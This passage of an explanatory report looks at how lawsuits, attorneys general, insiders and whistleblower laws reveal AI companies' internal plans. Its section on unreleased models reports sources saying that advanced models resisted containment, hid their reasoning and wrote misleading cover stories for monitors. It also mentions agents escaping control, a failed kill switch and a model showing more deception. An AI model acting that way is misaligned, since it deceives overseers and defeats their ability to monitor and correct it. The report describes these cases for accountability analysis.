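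The fourth test, a statement on the same matter, is a problem for the whole comparison because the most definite assurances about the nonprofit went to Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI's board until February 2018 and so was not an outsider. Those assurances may have misled him, but they were not public. OpenAI's public statements were vaguer and described its structure at the time. The dates, the fifth test, overlap well enough, but without a contradictory public statement that doesn't establish a gap between OpenAI's plans and what it told the public.

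The journal is therefore mostly evidence of one person's thinking, though it is unusually sincere. When asked in court who his audience was, Brockman answered "Myself", according to Cohen in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. He wasn't writing to impress a manager or win a budget. But people also use diaries to try out ideas they later reject, so an honest private entry can still be a poor guide to what a company will do.

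A less famous exhibit may reveal more about OpenAI's plans. The judge's ruling describes a proposed restructuring that Altman, by then chief executive, shared with Microsoft, the company's largest investor, in February 2022. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". In 2023, OpenAI still stated on its website that the nonprofit fully controlled the business. That was true, but few readers would have guessed that the chief executive had proposed ending that control. In June 2024, The Information reported that Altman had told shareholders the company might become a for-profit business outside the nonprofit's control. The 2022 exhibit became public more than a year after that report.

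### A strategy paper and a pirate library

OpenAI has also had to produce documents in a case to which it was not a party. In 2025, a federal judge was deciding how to remedy Google's illegal monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department wanted evidence about competition from AI. One exhibit was a heavily redacted OpenAI strategy paper for the first half of 2025, written in late 2024. In it, OpenAI said it would start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that knew its users and could help with almost any task they did on a computer.

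The paper meets the tests for authority and planning, but it doesn't contradict any public statement. Altman had told MIT Technology Review in May 2024 that he wanted an assistant that knew everything about a user's life. The paper added a timetable and some detail about competitors. It became public within months, while OpenAI was still carrying out the plan, which shows that disclosure through a lawsuit can be quick if someone else's case happens to be at the right stage.

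Meta's internal messages come closer to contradicting its public statements. A group of authors sued the company in 2023 for training its Llama models on their books. Documents unsealed in January 2025 showed employees discussing Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated books. According to one email, the AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. One condition was that Meta would not disclose this publicly. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that all the training data came from "publicly available sources".

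The statement's wording leaves some doubt about whether it was false or only misleading. Anyone could download books from LibGen, so Meta could argue that the statement was literally true, but most readers would not have taken it to include a pirate library. The documents are strong evidence of concealment because they record a decision about what to tell the public as well as what to do.

Meta had tried to keep much of this material sealed. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed to avoid bad publicity rather than to protect business secrets. The authors lost their main claim in June 2025, when he ruled for Meta on whether training on their books was fair use, but the documents stayed public.

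### What lawsuits miss

People need a legal claim of their own to use discovery. Suspecting a company of misleading them isn't enough, and even a large donor may not have a claim. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, explained in *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) that people who dislike what a charity does with their money can generally only stop giving. The judge let Musk sue anyway, after OpenAI argued at length that he had no right to. A member of the public who had only believed OpenAI's website would have had no case.

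The claim also determines what lawyers look for. Musk's claim concerned a charity's structure, so the exhibits contain a lot about control and money but little about internal deployment or safety testing. The authors suing Meta looked for documents about books. A plan to automate AI research might sit in the same company's files for years without being relevant to any lawsuit.

Many cases also end before the best documents come out. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, so there was no trial and there were no trial exhibits. Cases that do go to trial can take a very long time. Brockman's most quoted journal entry was more than eight years old when the public read it. Cohen reports that Brockman stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023, without saying why, so a future plaintiff will find no such record of later decisions.

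### What state attorneys general can demand

State attorneys general face fewer of these obstacles. California's Attorney General supervises charities in the state and can demand their records during an investigation without filing a lawsuit or showing that the office has lost money. Delaware's Attorney General has similar powers over OpenAI because its nonprofit is incorporated there.

Both attorneys general began examining OpenAI's proposed restructuring in 2024. That December, OpenAI announced that it intended to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control. In May 2025, while Musk's lawyers were still gathering documents about 2017, OpenAI reversed course and said that the nonprofit would stay in control, partly because of its discussions with the two attorneys general.

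In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised restructuring. Under the terms, the nonprofit appoints the new corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance, so they should hear of some future plans before the public does.

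The public learned much less from these reviews than from Musk's failed lawsuit. The attorneys general published the terms they had agreed to but not the internal records they had examined, and California's public-records law exempts its attorney general's investigative files. Such records usually come out only if the state goes to court, as California did in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's restructuring ended in an agreement, so outsiders still can't compare what the company told the two offices with what it told everyone else.

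## Accounts by employees and former employees

Employees can describe a plan while a company is still carrying it out, and they don't need a legal claim to do so. They may also know about decisions that nobody wrote down. But their accounts depend on memory, judgement and what each person could see, so outsiders need other evidence to check them.

| Form of account | Example | What it can best establish | Corroboration it needs |
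|---|---|---|---|
| Named testimony with documents | Frances Haugen on Facebook | What staff wrote, knew and decided | Confirmation that the documents are genuine, the pages around the quotations, and public statements from the same period |
| Named testimony without documents | Jacob Coxon on Anthropic, David Robinson on OpenAI | What the witness personally saw or did | Proof of the witness's role, and a record or another first-hand witness |
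| Anonymous accounts to reporters | Fortune's and Axios' sources on OpenAI and Anthropic | That several insiders make the same claim | Sources who learned of the matter separately, and a later document, event or admission |

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's response to political misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material before leaving the company in May 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them that September. In October she testified to a Senate subcommittee under her own name.

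The clearest gap between what Facebook said and what it did involved a programme called cross-check. Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone, but cross-check gave prominent users special treatment and exempted some from the rules altogether. By 2020 it covered at least 5.8 million people. Staff wrote in a confidential 2019 review, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." In June 2021 Facebook still told its Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions, that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. After the Journal's story, the board concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and the company conceded that it should not have said "a small number of decisions".

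This evidence meets all five tests for a real gap. The documents were authentic and described an active Facebook programme, and the company made a specific statement about the programme while it was still running.

Other documents were more open to interpretation. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for the other 11 of the 12 problems in the study, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Haugen's broader charge, that Facebook repeatedly chose profit over safety, also required a judgement about executives' motives. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected that charge.

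A Facebook spokeswoman also said that Haugen had worked at the company for less than two years, managed nobody and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. That is a fair objection to her account of executives' motives, but it has little bearing on cross-check, because other employees had written the review and anyone could read it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the company's promise of computing power. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence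 alignment" and says it expects many teams to contribute.

Most readers of the opening paragraph would have expected the new team to get the computing power, but under the later passage, other teams could share it. Neither passage gives a yearly schedule, and both refer to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew.

By May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people, days after Sutskever and Leike left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter and always gave the team far less than the promised share, and that leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between reviews. They said that Bob McGrew,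 the vice president of research, was the executive who relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither McGrew, Murati nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, which former staff could lose under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. But Leike had already posted under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". That September, Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it worsened after Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said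 the team had struggled from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that they were repeating an agreed story.

The case that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker than the case that it gave the team too little computing power. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power in the first year and still been on track, and it would have until July 2027 to deliver most of the 20%.

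daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation which found that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. This later figure presents the same difficulty, because outsiders can't calculate the shortfall without knowing which total it refers to. If the company's capacity had tripled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, slightly more than an even schedule required for a year.

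In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI asking what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or what percentage it was dedicating if it did not mean to keep that promise (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, eventually replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman then posted that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024).

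The 2023 announcement does not support that reading, because it describes the Superalignment team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep. Anyone can find this discrepancy by comparing the public statements, without relying on anonymous sources.

The quarterly allocation records would resolve most of the remaining questions by showing how much computing power each team received and whether anyone had reserved a larger share for later years. If no schedule ever existed, the pledge may have been closer to an official goal than to a plan that OpenAI secretly abandoned.

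### What the "Right to Warn" signatories wrote

Saunders was also one of 13 people who signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories, including all four who still worked there, withheld their names.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter signed by current and former employees of AI companies, states that these companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm are. According to the letter, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all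 of them to volunteer it. They argued that until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

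The signatories attached no internal documents and did not accuse any company of a particular false statement. Their letter is good evidence of which subjects insiders think outsiders know too little about, since several signatories had worked on those subjects, but it doesn't show what the missing information is. State and EU laws have since required developers to disclose part of that information, though often only to regulators.

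### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew far more attention than most, and press coverage of both mixed claims about the companies with opinions about the future.

Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that can improve itself. Stanciuc notes that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake, and believed that private companies should not make these decisions alone. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview, adds that Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere.

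According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe, though that alone wouldn't show that their plans differ from what they announce.

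Anthropic did not immediately comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply supports Coxon's account of what senior people believe. It also narrows the gap Coxon described, because a senior person had now expressed the same fear publicly.

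Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards makes failures inevitable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to adopt the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and airports.

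| Statement | What kind of claim it is | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: senior people express more fear in private than in the press | Factual, about conduct he witnessed | Messages, or other people who heard both versions |
| Coxon: AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Only later events |
| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Factual, about work he leads | Anthropic's research plans |
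| Robinson: OpenAI strengthens safeguards after problems emerge | Factual, about a practice he worked with | Release dates, incident reports and records of safety changes |
| Robinson: OpenAI is not being careful enough | Opinion about acceptable risk | No single record, though comparison with other industries helps |

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that the company did so on 28 September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. This is evidence for OpenAI's reply, but it doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can stop one bad model and still rely too heavily on fixing problems after release.

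Robinson was unusually well placed to know whether OpenAI's safety reports matched its internal test results, but press coverage of his essay mentions no allegation that they didn't. He criticized the company's pace and culture, and OpenAI had openly described its approach as "iterative deployment" for years. His testimony is therefore a serious criticism of a public strategy and does not reveal a secret one.

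### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios published Mills's story about powerful models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. More than two dozen sources told her that these models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, but others were not convinced.

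Outside evidence supports parts of this account. Notably, the companies made a joint announcement about cryptography in December, and OpenAI reportedly admitted to California's Attorney General that it had repeatedly lost control of agents. This evidence makes the sources look well informed, but it doesn't confirm that containment is impossible.

The sources' statements about executives are harder to assess. Employees told Mills they feared their leaders would choose profit over safety, which isn't evidence that the leaders have decided to do so. Several also thought those leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mills also quotes public warnings from leaders of both companies, including Altman's praise for his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry. The count of more than two dozen sources covers the whole story, so readers can't tell how many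 people supported any one claim.

### Why employees' beliefs are not company plans

A day later, Axios reported on a view held by some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios' sources described a consensus among these employees that once AI is far more capable than people, humans will and should safely hand over decision-making authority instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models to preserve it.

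Other outlets broadened the claim as they repeated it. Yeni Şafak's headline changed "some employees" to an "Anthropic view", and NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* described the view as reportedly common inside the company. Someone who saw only these later versions could easily have taken the view for company policy.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that handing government over to AI was a terrible idea for the same reasons autocracy is, and that if he believed in it, he would be arguing for it publicly. He also accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that does a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Newsweek reported that Axios stood by its story.

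Both accounts could be accurate, since Amodei described his own position and Axios described what some of his colleagues believed. His earlier remarks fit that position less clearly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address a February interview in which he favoured letting AI take over decisions where lives or safety were at stake, or his late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be leaders giving orders to humans. The February remark may fit his distinction between tasks and government. He could have made the prediction without wanting it to come true.

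The Axios story does not reveal a plan, even if every employee it describes sincerely holds the view. Those employees may have no authority over the decision, and a belief about how humanity should eventually share power has no budget, deadline or assigned staff. The belief would become evidence of a plan if, for example, Anthropic's managers approved a date after which Claude could start a training run without human permission.

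Anthropic's share prospectus contains firmer evidence about what the company already delegates. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Around the same time, Amodei said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Outsiders can compare that statement with future disclosures about how much humans still review, and would learn more from this than from another survey of employees' opinions.

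The beliefs are still useful as a lead, because people who think a handover is desirable may object less when someone proposes removing a human check. If they run the relevant teams, the proposal is more likely to pass. An investigator who hears of such a belief should ask who holds it, what decisions they control and whether they have proposed anything specific.

### Motive, vantage point and compartmentalisation

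Insiders usually want something from speaking out, and so do the people who dispute their accounts. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within weeks of criticising OpenAI. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. Coxon left the industry, so he had no new AI employer to please, but he may have wanted to build support for a slowdown. The executives who publicly opposed handing power to AI work for Anthropic's competitors. These motives do not make the statements false, but a claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as Hubinger's admission about his own employer probably did.

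People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of a company's staff. Satisfied employees rarely publish essays about why they stayed.

An employee's job title is a poor guide to what they could see. Some reports in early 2024 described Sutskever as still helping to lead the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after November 2023. The team's ordinary members knew how much computing power they had requested and received. They were less able to know how much OpenAI had allotted to other teams or planned to provide in 2026. Coxon could describe pretraining researchers' attitudes first-hand, but his job gave him no obvious view of board decisions.

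Several witnesses are stronger evidence than one only if they learned of the matter separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkfield, the invented developer, has a hidden plan to automate its research, and that an insider is twice as likely to report such a plan if it exists as if it doesn't. Reports from five insiders with independent knowledge would multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the chance to about 78%. If all five had heard the story from the same colleague, they would count as one witness, and the chance would rise only to about 18%. Reporters often can't publish enough about anonymous sources for readers to tell whether their accounts are independent.

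Companies can make independent knowledge rarer by compartmentalising, giving each employee only the information needed for their own work. Haugen could copy so much because Facebook let staff read a great deal of one another's research on its internal network. The company restricted some of the network's discussion groups after her disclosures. Frontier developers also have rules on access to information. Days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information.

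If Larkfield compartmentalised information, an engineer might know that managers had reserved thousands of chips from April, a recruiter might know that managers had stopped hiring junior researchers, and a safety reviewer might know that fewer code changes were arriving for approval. Each could truthfully say that they knew of no plan to automate research. An investigator who interviewed all three might still infer the plan if each described what they had seen and not just what they believed the company was doing.

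## Legal protection for whistleblowers

A company can usually fire an employee who reveals its plans, and may also be able to sue. Most US whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report a violation of the law, and many important plans, such as keeping the best model for internal use, are legal.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, gives the example of a company that releases a model after safety tests show it can, with a little coaxing, give effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Unless the release broke some law, California's main whistleblower statute would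 not protect an employee who warned the government.

### California's general law and SB 53

That statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies to every industry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, employees may report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute or regulation, so an employee who is wrong can still be protected. An employer that retaliates faces a lawsuit and a fine of up to $10,000.

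Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. The presumption helps because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The presumption might not help in a case like this, because objecting to a lawful launch is not reporting a violation.

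SB 53 indirectly widened these protections by creating new violations to report. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, any employee in California can now tell the Attorney General that a developer has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or that a large developer is not following its safety framework. This is probably the law's most useful effect for someone who knows that an internal plan contradicts a public safety claim.

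The law also protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks that this could mean anyone who works on information security or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Legislators removed contractors from the protections late in the process, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

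The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. LawAI observes that this definition apparently excludes the risk of 49 deaths, of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or of a cyberattack of any size that a person directed the model to carry out. An employee who knows only that Larkfield, the invented developer, plans to automate its research would have to connect the plan to such a danger.

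These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so the term may not cover members of Congress. The text that the California State Legislature passed protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, which don't include journalists. But *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), written by two whistleblower lawyers and published by Bloomberg Government, says the law prohibits agreements that would bar employees from speaking publicly.

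Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses. LawAI identifies two weaknesses. The law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who made a report, which may be easy if few people can use the channel. And employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause.

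In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation might deter other employees from speaking up. The Bloomberg Government article criticizes SB 53 for not explicitly allowing compensation for lost earnings or distress, but LawAI expects employees could recover damages under the wider Labor Code.

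The public may learn a little from these reports, because from January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of those the office has reviewed.

### Securities law

Anyone can report a suspected securities violation to the SEC, whether or not they work for the company. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. Under Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

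These incentives have become less reliable. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, reports that SEC whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal 2025 and that the agency now puts less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities violations or certain kinds of fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public. These protections are useful if a company has misled investors about a plan, but much less useful if the plan endangers the public and the company has told investors nothing false.

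### The EU Directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects anyone who reports a breach they learned of through work, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, and it also protects their relatives from retaliation at work. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so an employee can report an unlawful plan before the company carries it out. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

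The directive protects an employee who discloses information publicly, such as by going to the press, if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, if the employee reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Once the employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

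But the AI Act, like SB 53, leaves many plans unregulated, and the directive covers a lawful plan only if the plan would defeat the purpose of EU rules. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so it would be of little practical use to a developer's staff in San Francisco.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the country who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify.

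Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. A successful complaint would bring reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and other damages. No contract could waive these rights.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and nobody had reported its passage by early December. Three broader bills on frontier AI are also before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point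 out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 (in force) | Employees | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages; fine of up to $10,000 |
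| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders, legal fees, probably damages |
| SEC rules and Sarbanes-Oxley (in force) | Anyone, for tips to the SEC; staff of listed companies and their contractors, for Sarbanes-Oxley | Suspected securities violations and some kinds of fraud | The SEC; under Sarbanes-Oxley, also managers, other federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, back pay; an award for some tips |
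| EU Directive (covers the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers, contractors, shareholders, former staff | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in some cases | Set by national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, dangers the company has not properly addressed | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

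### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A protected employee may still worry about being sued. Technology companies usually require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which cover confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement can even prohibit criticism based entirely on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce either against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure in advance. LawAI criticised an early draft of SB 53 because it banned company policies that prevent reporting but didn't mention contracts. The final version also bans contracts that prevent reporting.

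Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed no agreement. Larkfield's training methods, and perhaps its release schedule, would qualify as trade secrets if the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret and they were valuable because rivals didn't know them. Someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit and even criminal charges.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides immunity for some confidential reports. The immunity covers a disclosure to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the person makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers court filings made under seal. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public.

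This immunity does not cover every report that SB 53 protects. SB 53 prohibits a company from retaliating against a safety researcher who tells California's Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, even if the danger involves no violation. The federal immunity covers only suspected violations, so the researcher could not safely rely on it if such a report contained trade secrets. A judge might treat a lawsuit by the company as unlawful retaliation, though SB 53 does not explicitly provide for this.

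Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal immunity protects a person from liability under trade-secret law but does not mention dismissal, so a company might argue that it fired someone for the breach and not for the report. The safest course for most employees is to see a lawyer before reporting, since the immunity covers what they tell the lawyer if the purpose is to report a suspected violation.

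### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit paperwork had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

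Days later Vox published documents that made this harder to accept. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that managed employees' equity, and several passages in them gave the company broad power to take equity back or stop former staff from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Kwon said OpenAI had noticed the problem about a month before the story, and that it was his fault nobody had caught it sooner.

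These documents show that OpenAI had given itself the power to take people's equity and that its staff used this power as a threat. They are weaker evidence of what Altman knew, because chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. His statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity could be true, since the threat would work even if the company never carried it out.

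OpenAI apologised, told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove the terms from future exit paperwork. But the company made these changes under public pressure, and as LawAI points out, the contract law that had let it impose the terms stayed the same. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule against impeding reports.

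### Three disclosures at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield promises, in its safety framework and a blog post, that a person reviews every change to its training code. An engineer in San Francisco knows that nobody has done this since April and reports it confidentially to California's Attorney General. Section 1102.5 protects the engineer, even if the engineer has no responsibility for safety, because both the post and the failure to follow the framework may breach SB 53. The federal immunity covers any trade secrets in the report. If Larkfield fires the engineer six weeks later, it must rebut the presumption of retaliation. The engineer should still copy only the records needed to support the report, because courts are less sympathetic to people who take large numbers of unrelated files.

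A policy employee in the same office tells a journalist that Larkfield will stop selling its strongest models next year and use them only for its own research. The plan is lawful, and Larkfield has always declined to comment on it. The employee has almost no protection. Neither Californian law covers disclosures to the press, the federal immunity does not apply, and even the EU Directive would normally require a breach of the law. Larkfield could fire the employee and sue for breach of contract. The journalist's right to publish would not protect the employee from being fired. If Larkfield had told investors that it would keep selling those models, the employee could have reported the plan to the SEC instead.

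The third person works in Texas for a testing firm that Larkfield has hired. This contractor discovers that Larkfield has been running a powerful model internally for months. Larkfield assessed the risks but left the results out of the summaries it must send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The contractor tells the Attorney General. Larkfield has probably broken SB 53, but California's protections cover only employees, and Texas has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers. The federal immunity covers contractors too, so Larkfield would struggle to win a trade-secret case, but it could still ask the testing firm to take the contractor off the project.

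Location and whether the company is publicly listed can change this result. New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors who report dangers to public safety. If Larkfield were listed and had also misled investors about the deployment, Sarbanes-Oxley might apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the act protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

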